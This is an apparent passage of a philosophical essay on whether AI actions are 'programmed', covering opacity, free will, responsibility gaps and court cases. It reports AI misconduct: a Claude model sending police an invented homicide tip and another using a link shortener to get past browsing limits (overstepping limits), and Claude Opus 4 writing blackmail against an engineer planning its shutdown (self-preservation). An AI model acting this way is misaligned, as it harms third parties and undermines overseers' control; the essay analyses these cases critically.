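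Anthropic could reconstruct the model's task, which was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip...* (2026) quotes from the company's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". One of the pages had a tip form, and the model filled it in and sent it.

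No written rule prohibited sending an ordinary form, but that gap in the instructions doesn't explain what the model wrote. In its tip, the model mentioned "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of a perpetrator. The model could have chosen a harmless task, such as finding the date of the crime on the page, or filled in the form without sending it. The training data may have contained many examples of people completing forms with plausible text, but that is a guess, and it would fit almost any invented message.

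Anthropic also described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The label fits another case in the report, in which a model used a link-shortening service to get past the limits of its browsing tool. It fits the false tip less well, because the model does not seem to have faced an obstacle. Even where it fits, the label describes a pattern without identifying the training data, reward or internal mechanism behind it.

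Engineers could learn more by running the task again on a saved, offline copy of the page. Suppose the model sent a false tip in 30 of 100 runs with the original instructions, and in none when the instructions also banned submitting forms. The missing ban would then be enough to explain why the tip went out. To explain why the model invented a witness, they could vary the task, for example by asking it only to test whether the form worked, and see whether it still made up a sighting.

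Anthropic instead tried to prevent the behaviour. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was modifying the training. Without a connection, a model cannot send anything to the police, whatever its reasons for trying. Changing the training could reveal more about the cause if Anthropic publishes what it changed and how often the behaviour occurs before and after the change.

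### How specific the explanations were

The table lists explanations from most to least specific. An explanation is highly specific if it names an element that someone could change and the steps by which that element led to the action. It is moderately specific if it names the element but leaves important steps unexplained, and weakly specific if it offers more than one possible cause or mainly describes the behaviour.

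| Case | What investigators or the company found | Specificity | Does the repair support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Discarded positions, no provision for crossing elsewhere, a written delay, an inattentive operator | High, except for the changing classifications | Yes for the software changes as a whole, in a replay of the same scene |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised instruction | High | Yes; the replies stopped when xAI removed it |
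| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | A designed feature combined with a new prediction method | High for the interaction; open whether the method was learned | Unclear; incidents continued, possibly from other causes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Particular lines in the prompt | Moderate to high | Yes, according to xAI's experiments, without published figures |
| Goblins | A reward for a playful personality | Moderate to high | Partly; no result yet for a model trained without it |
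| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent's wrong answer | High for the last step; low for why the car needed to ask | No specific repair reported |
| GPT-4o | An update with several changes, including a reward from user ratings | Moderate | Yes for the update; no for the reward alone |
| Waymo, construction zones | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | Low | It cannot separate them |
| Claude's false tip | A gap in the instructions | Moderate for why no rule stopped it; low for what the model wrote | No; cutting the connection works whatever the cause |

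## Whether either argument about programming succeeds

After any of these incidents, one person might say that the system merely followed its programming, since a computer can only run code. Another might answer that nobody programmed the behaviour, since even the company couldn't say exactly what caused it. Here are the two arguments with their premises written out.

The argument from code:

1. Every output comes from running code on data that people chose.
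2. Whatever follows from those choices is programmed.
3. Therefore the system merely follows its programming.

The argument from tracing:

1. If an action is programmed, some element of the code or data explains it.
2. For some actions, nobody can find such an element.
3. Therefore those actions are not programmed.

Published versions of the two arguments are usually shorter. In a footnote to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) state the conclusion of the argument from code, that machines do not "decide" or "choose" but "execute processes" in line with their programming or construction. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* comes close to the argument from tracing. It describes machines that "decide for themselves what to learn and how", meaning that they learn in ways their programmers did not intend and in some cases cannot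 understand.

### What people chose

The claim that every output comes from running code on chosen data is nearly true, but hardware faults are an exception. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data.

The word "chose" is harder to defend, because developers never read most of the web pages they collect, and some training data come from earlier models, like the sample conversations that spread OpenAI's goblins. Nobody at Waymo chose what the taxi's cameras recorded on the Old Kent Road. A more careful premise would be that every output comes from running code on some input, with parameters that result from procedures people set up. This is true of both the taxi and the chatbot as long as the hardware works, and it is strong enough for the argument from code.

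### What follows from a choice

The premise that whatever follows from those choices is programmed is much weaker, because someone can choose one thing without choosing everything that follows from it. The organisers of a lottery choose the balls, the drum and the time of the draw, and the winning numbers follow from these and the laws of physics. But the organisers do not choose the winning numbers, and it would be fraud if they did.

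The premise is true of nearly everything a trained network does if "programmed" has its execution or training meaning. It is false in the instruction and intention meanings, because nobody wrote or wanted the advice about bleach, even though it follows from what the developers supplied. The argument from code seems convincing because a listener can accept the premise in a weak meaning and then hear the conclusion in a strong one, which logicians call equivocation.

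A defender could keep to the weak meanings throughout. The argument would then be sound apart from the word "merely", but we would learn very little from its conclusion. The conclusion would be equally true whether the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, gave a correct one, or refused to answer, so it would not explain why the chatbot did one rather than another.

### Genes and upbringing

If any behaviour that results from other people's choices is programmed, then much human behaviour is programmed too. A girl who grows up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese because her parents chose to live there, and adults decided on her school and her bedtime. But nobody chose her genes, except in the sense that her parents chose each other. On this premise, then, people are only partly programmed. A defender of the argument can reply that this is how people differ from machines, since developers set up nearly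 everything that shaped the chatbot.

That difference is real, but it is one of degree. Suppose parents select an embryo for its genes and teach the child at home from a fixed curriculum. More of what the child says would result from their choices, but in saying it she would be no closer to carrying out an instruction. Or suppose a faulty script copies the wrong folder into a network's training data. Less of the network's behaviour would result from anyone's choice, but the network would run exactly as if someone had picked the folder on purpose.

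The defender could drop the reference to choices and say that a system is programmed if its behaviour follows from factors outside its control. Genes and upbringing then fully count as programming, so people are programmed too. Some philosophers accept this result. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2024) describes sceptics who think that what people call free choices are no more under their control than reflexes. Such a sceptic can consistently say that chatbots merely follow their programming, but has to say the same of people.

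Developers have a kind of control that parents lack. They can copy a network, run it again from the same starting point, or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But developers can choose which version runs without specifying each thing it does.

### Why a missing explanation proves little

The argument from tracing is ambiguous in its claim that nobody can find an element that explains the action. This might mean that no *single* element explains it, which is common and shows nothing about programming. Even in a fully hand-written planner, a decision to wait can depend on a dozen rules, none of which would have been enough alone. Similarly, if a language model is trained on fifty web pages containing the same falsehood, removing one page makes almost no difference to whether the model repeats it.

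The premise might also mean that no *known* element explains the action. In that case, it describes only what investigators know. For example, nobody knew why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins until the company compared how its rewards scored different outputs. The cause, a reward for a playful personality, had been there all along, and finding it didn't change how the earlier replies had been produced.

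The argument would be much stronger if no such element existed, but failed searches don't show that. Creel points out that in a bare sense anyone can trace the path a program took, because each step follows from the one before. The nearest thing to an exception is a random number taken from physical noise, such as tiny fluctuations in an electronic circuit. There might then be nothing in the code or data that explains why the chatbot drew "safe" and not "dangerous". But the code triggered the draw and the parameters set the odds, so the reply would still come from a programmed random process.

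A modest version of the argument works. An action is programmed in the instruction meaning only if someone wrote an instruction that called for it. For many actions of trained networks, no one wrote such an instruction, so those actions are not programmed in that meaning. Engineers can often establish this without knowing what caused the action. They can run the same source code on the same recorded scene with parameters from another training run. If the car now waits where it turned before, the source code alone did not call for the turn.

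### What opacity is

The standard definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque to anyone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. What counts as relevant varies. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as an important part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

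Under this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The taxi's turn could be opaque to a passenger and much less so to a Waymo engineer, and it could stop being opaque to the engineer within a week. Whether someone wrote an instruction for the turn doesn't vary by person or time. Essential opacity is closer to a fact about the system, because it depends on what humans in general can know, but an explanation that no human can grasp may still exist.

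Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers this definition too narrow, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This second view fits the evidence on neural networks, where researchers have traced only part of the route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Creel objects to Humphreys's emphasis on speed because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs.

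Creel also divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds:

| Kind | What a person knows | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The high-level rules by which the system turns input into output | Engineers know how a network learned but not what procedure it learned |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | A ready-made function for integration silently does something other than the programmer expects |
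| Run | What happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the input | A cosmic ray flips a digit |

People can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Suppose Waymo kept the taxi's sensor recordings, the software version and all the intermediate numbers. Its engineers would have much run transparency, but they might be unable to state any general rule by which the network decides when to turn. Developers of a language model know how it was trained and understand the short code that multiplies and adds, but they mostly lack functional transparency about the procedure that training produced.

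Replaying also helps people investigate neural networks, though they tend to overlook this. Developers who have saved the input, the parameters and the random seed can often repeat a language model's bad reply exactly, then repeat it with one thing changed. Engineers cannot repeat an aircraft crash this way. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes that aircraft carry black boxes so that engineers can reconstruct a crash, and that language models have nothing equivalent. But developers usually have enough records of what a model did and have more trouble interpreting them.

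In the comments below Schliesser's article, Kenny Easwaran compares relying on a language model with relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is often just as hard to follow. D. S. Battistoli replies that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but no auditor could map how a language model arrived at its output. The Dallas experiment shows that this is too pessimistic, though such an audit takes hours and often fails. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that many of our own brain processes are also inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. But someone who can't say why a tune came into their head hasn't shown that it had no cause.

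### Secrecy, unpredictability and randomness

Opacity, secrecy, unpredictability and randomness can each occur without the others, though people often confuse opacity with the other three. The table is based on what a system's makers know, and "secret" means that they withhold how the system works.

| System | Opaque to its makers | Secret | Unpredictable for its makers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
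| A short hand-written speed limit that a company does not publish | No | Yes | No | No |
| A published network that reliably stops at red lights | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| A line of code that throws an electronic die | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turing's number program on the Manchester computer | No | Yes | No, if they work through the steps | No |
| A published language model that always takes the highest-scoring word | Yes | No | Often | No, apart from rounding |

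Secrecy makes a process opaque to outsiders by Humphreys's definition. According to *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), the sociologist Jenna Burrell counted corporate secrecy as one of three forms of opacity, along with users' lack of technical knowledge and the inscrutability of machine learning itself. Creel sets secrecy aside because it has a different remedy. A company can quickly end secrecy by publishing a document, but publishing a model's ten billion parameters would not by itself explain how the model works.

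Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many parts for anyone to examine, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human is in a position to understand them. They place nearly all networks trained on large datasets in both groups, partly because such systems have "self-determined a portion of their programs". That overstates what training does, since engineers write the procedure that adjusts the parameters and the network doesn't control it. Wood and Rebera's other reasons, such as layers whose meaning people can't fully identify, fit the evidence better.

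### Two cars that drive alike

Suppose two self-driving cars steer and brake identically for every possible sequence of sensor signals, but engineers wrote one car's planner by hand and the other car runs a trained network. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar case for conversation, a machine that looks up its replies in a table of all possible conversations. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) contrasts this machine with language models, which do not search stored text. Nobody could write such a table for driving, because even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The hand-written planner would have to work by rules, but the thought experiment requires only that such rules could exist.

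The cars are equally safe, and a passenger couldn't tell them apart. But when both wait for a motorbike, only the first is following an instruction that someone wrote. Driving behaviour alone therefore can't show whether an action was programmed in the sense that someone wrote an instruction calling for it. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to change the behaviour, because engineers can edit a written rule but would have to retrain the network.

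Suppose someone types all ten billion of the network's parameters into a source code file. A reader with enough patience could work out everything the car does from that file. The car still seems to be learned rather than hand-written, because the numbers came from training and the typist chose none of them. Source code and parameters differ in how people arrived at their contents, whichever file stores them.

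### A perfect tracing tool

If someone invented a tool that explained any output completely, opacity would disappear for anyone able to read its reports. For the taxi on the Old Kent Road, the tool would list every recorded drive that contributed to the turn, with its exact share, and every step inside the network. Humphreys similarly says that the opacity of scientific simulations would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations.

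The taxi made its turn in June, before the tool existed. If the turn was "not programmed" because nobody could trace it, inventing the tool would make it programmed months later. It would also be programmed only for people who had bought the tool. A defender of the argument from tracing could say that "nobody can find" means nobody ever could, even with perfect tools. But perfect tools would find an explanation for every action of the taxi, so the premise that some have none would be false.

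The tool wouldn't make the argument from code succeed either. Its report might list 40,000 recorded drives, the weight of the collision penalty and a weak response to headlights in the evening sun, but none of these is an instruction to turn in front of a motorbike. After reading the report, however, Waymo's engineers would know about the weak response. If they left it in place because they thought the risk was worth taking, later turns like this would come closer to being programmed in the intention meaning.

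### A written program nobody understands

Some hand-written programs are also opaque. Creel discusses climate models, which combine separate models of the atmosphere, clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. As scientists add parts, they also add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. A model may appear to follow a general procedure even though its kludges have changed what it computes. Even widely used scientific software can contain undetected errors. Cosmologists found some in two standard packages only when they used both to calculate the same function and compared the results.

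A hypothetical driving program has 50 million lines, all written by people. An engineer who spent five seconds on each line, working eight hours a day without a day off, would need about 24 years to read it once. If it had 2,000 modules, almost two million pairs of modules might affect each other. If the car stopped in the middle of an empty road, its makers might never find out why. The stop would still be programmed in the instruction meaning, because every step followed from written instructions and a reader could in theory work out the action from them.

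This case is a counterexample to the argument from tracing, because the action was programmed but nobody can find the explanation for it. It also shows that we may learn little about people from the fact that an action was programmed in the instruction sense. Several hundred programmers wrote the lines that together stopped the car, perhaps over fifteen years, and none of them wrote an instruction with an empty road in mind.

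### What "merely" adds

The argument from code concludes that a machine *merely* follows its programming. "Merely" implies that the machine does nothing else worth mentioning, and neither premise supports that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". Critics infer that a system can't have some ability because it can be described in more basic terms, such as calculating statistics or predicting the next token. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

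List develops this point into a theory. A computer can be described as electricity flowing through microchips, as carrying out binary operations or, at a higher level, as running applications. Software engineers could not do without that higher-level description. People can also be described at several levels. List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that we are "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning cells. If people can choose despite this, consisting of simple operations doesn't stop an AI system from choosing either.

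On List's account, a system chooses freely if it is an agent with goals and something like beliefs, has alternatives, and controls its actions. Control requires that a high-level state be a "difference-making cause" of the action. Two things must be true:

1. Without the state, the system would not have performed the action.
2. With the state, it would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

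When someone raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote yes passes both tests. The exact state of every neuron fails the first, because the arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently. A slight change in the light alters nearly all the numbers inside a self-driving car's network, yet the car usually still waits for the motorbike. So the exact numbers don't make the difference, but something more general may, such as the network's having detected a motorbike.

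Researchers can test whether a high-level state affects a model's output by changing that state. In the Dallas experiment, the model answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its Texas features with California features, so the state did affect the answer. This is evidence that the model had a representation, but not that it had a goal. The evidence from Gagvani and colleagues' driving model is weaker, because amplifying features linked to hazards did not reliably make it brake.

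List's treatment of alternatives is less familiar. At the lowest level a deterministic system can do only one thing next. But a high-level description covers many low-level states, and these may lead to different actions. Let M be the description "waiting to turn, with a motorbike 40 metres away", and let m stand for each exact state that fits it. Then

P(turn | M) = Σ P(turn | m) × P(m | M)

Suppose that 1,000 equally likely low-level states fit the high-level description M, and that the car turns in 30 of them. For each state m, P(turn | m) is either 0 or 1, but P(turn | M) is 0.03, so both turning and waiting are possible given M. In List's view, these high-level possibilities are the ones that matter for choice, whether the system is a person or a machine.

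A system can also be predictable and still choose. List avoids alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still makes the choice.

### Objections to List

High-level alternatives are common, even among things that don't choose. A tossed coin, for example, may land on either side given any ordinary description of the toss. List can reply that a coin isn't an agent, but then the alternatives contribute little, and his whole account depends on deciding which systems are agents.

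List counts a system as an agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour better than not doing so. He denies that a simple chess computer has free will, although it considers moves and selects the one that scores best, because a simple rule leading from each position to the next explains its play at least as well. The same goes for a thermostat. But List is willing to say that an AI system chooses if it is so complex that such simple explanations are "practically infeasible".

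This has the same problem as the argument from tracing. What is feasible depends on the tools people have, so a perfect tracing tool could suddenly deprive a system of free will. List could answer that he treats a good explanation as an indicator of agency, not its definition, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. He could add that a complete trace would still not make the exact low-level state a difference-making cause. But the chess computer also has high-level states that make a difference, such as "the queen is under attack". To exclude it, List has to rely on which explanation is simpler, and it is hard to see how that could be independent of who is explaining.

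Others doubt that language models have anything like beliefs. The models may give inconsistent answers to different users, and some critics call them "stochastic parrots", systems that produce statistically fitting text without understanding it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* argues that a user who types "Mao Zedong was..." is asking which words are likely to come next, and that the model has no opinion about Mao. But List agrees with the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that internal states which work like beliefs could develop because they help a model predict text. Whether they do is largely an empirical question. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also grants that engineers built these models to predict tokens but rejects the word "just". It seems right to reject "merely" too. The critics may be correct about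 beliefs, but they need evidence about particular models, and the fact that a model runs code is not evidence that it lacks beliefs.

Another objection is that chatbots and self-driving cars act only when someone asks them to. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

Even if List is right about some AI system, this would not show that its actions were unprogrammed. A hand-written program could be complex enough to meet his conditions, and each of its choices would still follow from instructions. On his account, a system can choose while following a program, so neither can be inferred from the absence of the other.

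### Design decisions

Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, defends a view much closer to the argument from code. He writes that as long as there is no artificial general intelligence, whatever an AI system produces is "primarily the result of design decisions", including random factors and errors. People set the system's goals from outside. ChatGPT's answers vary because developers deliberately built in randomness. When a system fails to do what its operators want, they modify it, as they would any other tool. Rehak thinks that talk of machines acting or deciding distracts from the companies and authorities that build and use them.

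His account of how today's systems work is partly out of date or mistaken. He writes that self-driving cars use AI only to detect objects and to make improvements such as smoother steering, but learned networks now plan the paths of Waymo's and Tesla's cars. He also denies that AI systems have any internal representation of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the Texas features.

If errors and random factors count as results of design decisions, no outcome could count against the central claim. The word "primarily" is also hard to test when causes work together. For the line fitted to two points, switching to absolute errors moved w by 0.1, while removing the point (2, 3) moved it by 0.4. Another change to either the design or the data could have moved w further, so these figures don't show that the data is four times as important. Rehak might answer that selecting the data is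 a design decision too. But then "the result of design decisions" would cover whatever follows from what people set up, including the lottery organisers' numbers.

Rehak's practical point still holds despite these objections. Rewards, prompts, priorities and software releases were most of what people could change in the incidents that companies explained, and people had decided on all of them. OpenAI decided to reward a playful style, and it could remove that reward even though it had not decided on the goblins that resulted.

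Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a narrower case that is easier to defend. He separates interpretability, which concerns what happens inside the network, from transparency, by which he means that companies publish the system prompt, the training data and the criteria for assessing them. These are "conscious choices" that a company can disclose without understanding how the network works internally, so pointing to the mystery of neural networks does not answer a question about training data.

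Salvaggio is less convincing when he explains a particular output. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where emails implied that an engineer who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The model's text described blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Salvaggio says the text followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt, which by Anthropic's account left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. The prompt explains why blackmail was an option, but it was the same in the other 16 per cent of runs, so it can't alone explain why any given run produced blackmail. It also can't alone explain the 84 per cent rate, which depends on the model's parameters too.

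### Learned systems as a different kind of technology

Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer argued in 2025 that systems such as language models differ in kind from designed technology. As Perry and Ammari summarise his view, engineers develop a designed tool as a predefined means to a particular end. A language model acquires its features by learning, and after its first long stage of training it is "task-agnostic", meaning that it isn't yet for anything in particular. Operating it is therefore more like "strategic interaction" than giving a machine instructions. Schulz-Schaeffer describes such systems as "agentified human knowledge", in that they have learned from what people wrote and made and can use it to generate something new.

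Unlike Rehak's view, this one explains why companies discovered many uses of language models after training them, whereas the developers of a hammer or a braking system know what it is for before they build it. But further training and system prompts then give the model tasks, so a finished chatbot lies somewhere between a designed tool and the unspecialised model that Schulz-Schaeffer describes.

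Perry and Ammari extend the argument to cars, where it fits less well. A network trained on recorded drives to reproduce a driver's path has a predefined purpose, even though nobody wrote down how to achieve it. The argument fits better for a network Waymo uses whose training drew on Gemini, because Google did not develop Gemini for driving. Schulz-Schaeffer's distinction is about purpose, and a system can have a fixed purpose while its behaviour is learned.

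The idea of strategic interaction does describe how people use such cars. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The drivers had no rule to look up, so they had developed theories of what the system could "see". One had noticed that his car would not avoid "anything that does not look like a cone". Another explained that the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond, and the driver used this explanation to judge when to take over.

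These are high-level explanations of the sort List has in mind, and some of them help drivers predict what the car will do. Others are probably wrong. For example, a Polestar driver thought the system didn't get enough input on the empty roads of North Dakota and Montana to keep running. A timer that programmers wrote to switch the system off when it doesn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel could give the same impression, and an engineer could find out whether that was the cause by reading the code.

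## Who answers for an action that nobody wrote

Suppose a self-driving taxi turns across a motorcyclist's path and breaks her leg, and no engineer wrote an instruction for that turn. She wants someone to pay for her treatment and may also want someone to blame. Some philosophers think there may be nobody she can fairly blame. Courts and legislators have had to decide whether someone in her position can still claim compensation, and what she would have to prove.

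### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
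2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or check everything it will do, so they lack this control over some of its actions.
3. The operators lack it too, because the machine works too fast, has information they don't have, or runs where no expert can supervise it.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias writes that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, because everybody knows what candles do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine has no manual that lists what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which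 costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

The claim about makers fits today's systems less well than the machines Matthias had in mind. He was most concerned with machines that keep learning in use, so that their surroundings gradually replace the programmer as the main influence on them. Companies such as Waymo and OpenAI do most of their training before release, and can test the finished version as often as they like before the public uses it. Matthias also wrote that nobody can look at the information stored in a neural network, which is no longer entirely true. But he was right that makers can't foresee every action, because no set of tests covers every junction or question.

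### Control over the release

One reply to Matthias is that makers can be responsible for a machine's actions without controlling each one, because they control whether to release it. People at a taxi company choose the software version, the city, the amount of testing and the speed limit, even though no one there chooses a particular bad turn. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". In another footnote he rejects statistics as an answer, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors.

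Statistics seem more useful than he allows. Suppose tests show that a driving system turns too early once in every 2 million turns across traffic, and the company expects its cars to make 10 million such turns next year. It should expect about five early turns. If they occur independently, the chance of none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. If the managers release the system, they will be almost certain that some early turns will happen, even though they can't say where or when.

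Matthias could answer that being responsible for taking a risk is different from being responsible for the injury, but people don't usually separate the two so strictly. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking is responsible for hitting a passer-by, even though they could not have known who would be walking past.

This reply works less well if the company tested carefully and had no reason to expect that kind of error. Then there may be nobody to blame, but that can also happen without learning machines. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

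John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises several other replies. Sven Nyholm compares machines to supervised workers. A supervisor can be responsible for what subordinates do without controlling their every movement, and the same may be true of people who supervise and direct machines. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because either responsibility can be traced to humans or the demand that someone be responsible was mistaken from the start.

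Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will feel guilty whatever she does, and leaving the choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden. This may be a good argument when every option is terrible, but it doesn't apply to the motorcyclist's broken leg, because the taxi could have waited.

### Many people instead of none

Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and walk away. The parents are entitled to an answer from him when they ask what happened and whether he took care, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

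Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Two conditions are enough for it:

- The person caused the harm.
- The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault or foresight. If an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, Kiener suggests looking for people to answer for it among the software engineers, the testers, the people who checked compliance with regulations, the interface designers and the users. They may not be able to explain the network's calculations, but answering in Kiener's sense only requires them to give their reasons for acting. An engineer can explain why she thought the tests were sufficient without knowing what happened inside the network.

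Matthias defines responsibility in two ways. A responsible person either can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target of resentment, praise and similar reactions. Kiener's proposal directly addresses the first definition, so it stays on the subject even if, as a critic might object, answerability is weaker than blame. It mostly leaves the second definition alone. It is also unclear how much each person must have contributed to count as having caused the harm. If fifty people each approved a small part of the training data, and no part made a noticeable difference alone, it is hard to say whether all of them or none of them caused the accident.

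*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) warns against confusing cases where responsibility is hard to divide with a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible. It gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship had several design faults. It was hard to work out each person's share of the responsibility, but several people were clearly responsible. Concluding from this difficulty that nobody was responsible would be much like concluding that nobody programmed an action because its cause can't be found.

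Danaher cites a 2020 report for the European Commission that distinguishes several gaps in responsibility, including a culpability gap (nobody to blame), an accountability gap (nobody to explain the harm publicly) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay for it). A company can close the last two by publishing an investigation and paying the motorcyclist, even if no individual there deserves blame.

### A taxi that answers for itself

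The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby suggested in 2024 that the machine itself is sometimes responsible. In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, published in The Conversation, they imagine an empty self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk on its way to a passenger. They borrow an idea from medieval theologians, who asked how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their actions. On this view, the intellect works out which actions are possible, and the will selects one. People are not responsible if the intellect leaves them only one option, and they become more responsible as the will contributes more.

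Danks and Kirby compare a self-driving taxi's code and learning methods to the intellect, and compare to the will its choice among the options these leave open. The developers are responsible for what the taxi does at a crosswalk if they wrote down how it should behave there, but the taxi is responsible if the crosswalk had unusual markings or the taxi had learned something the developers didn't intend.

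Because this proposal makes responsibility depend on whether someone wrote an instruction, it would reward developers for leaving behaviour unwritten. Suppose two companies run identical fleets. One leaves behaviour at crosswalks entirely to training, and its taxis hit ten pedestrians a year in unexpected ways. The other adds a written rule to slow down at every crosswalk, and its taxis hit four. Under the proposal, the second company answers for four collisions and the first for none, even though the second company's rule prevented six. Similarly, the engineers of Uber's test car in Tempe would be responsible for the one-second delay they wrote, but perhaps not for failing to provide for people who cross outside crosswalks, which probably mattered more.

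Danks and Kirby could reply that they are discussing moral responsibility, not who should pay. They disagree about whether the company would be liable, and they allow developers and machines to share responsibility. They also count the choice of learning methods among the things developers supply. But if developers are responsible for that choice, they are at least partly responsible for leaving crosswalk behaviour to training, and whether anyone wrote the behaviour no longer determines who is responsible.

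It is also unclear what it would mean for a taxi to be responsible. Danks and Kirby themselves say that self-driving taxis almost certainly can't shape their own values, an ability most philosophers require of a moral agent. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that there is no point in holding something responsible if praise and punishment can't affect it mentally or physically. Engineers can retrain a taxi after a collision, but that repairs the taxi without giving the pedestrian an apology or any money.

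### Trading programs and the programmer's knowledge

The outcome of one well-known case depended partly on the claim that a program does only what its programmer wrote. On 19 April 2017, the trading company B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. At the going rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Software made the trades on both sides, and nobody noticed until the next day.

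The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how a trading program sold ether at a fallback price. Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update a program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders, and the list of available offers gradually emptied. Quoine's platform then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could not repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2, whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether into its trading program so that it would have a number to use if the list was empty.

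Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human on either side knew about these contracts when the programs made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court compared the programs to a kitchen blender. They "have no mind of their own", he wrote, and do only what someone has programmed them to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Most of the appeal judges agreed, but also counted anything the programmer or operator learned before the trade. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept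 his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from this. They found that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

The Court of Appeal based this approach on the programs being "deterministic", which it defined as always giving the same output for the same input. It then restated this as the program doing "just what it was programmed to do", which is a different property. A trained network can be deterministic even though nobody wrote down its outputs, and a program with a random element can still follow written instructions. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had typed the price himself.

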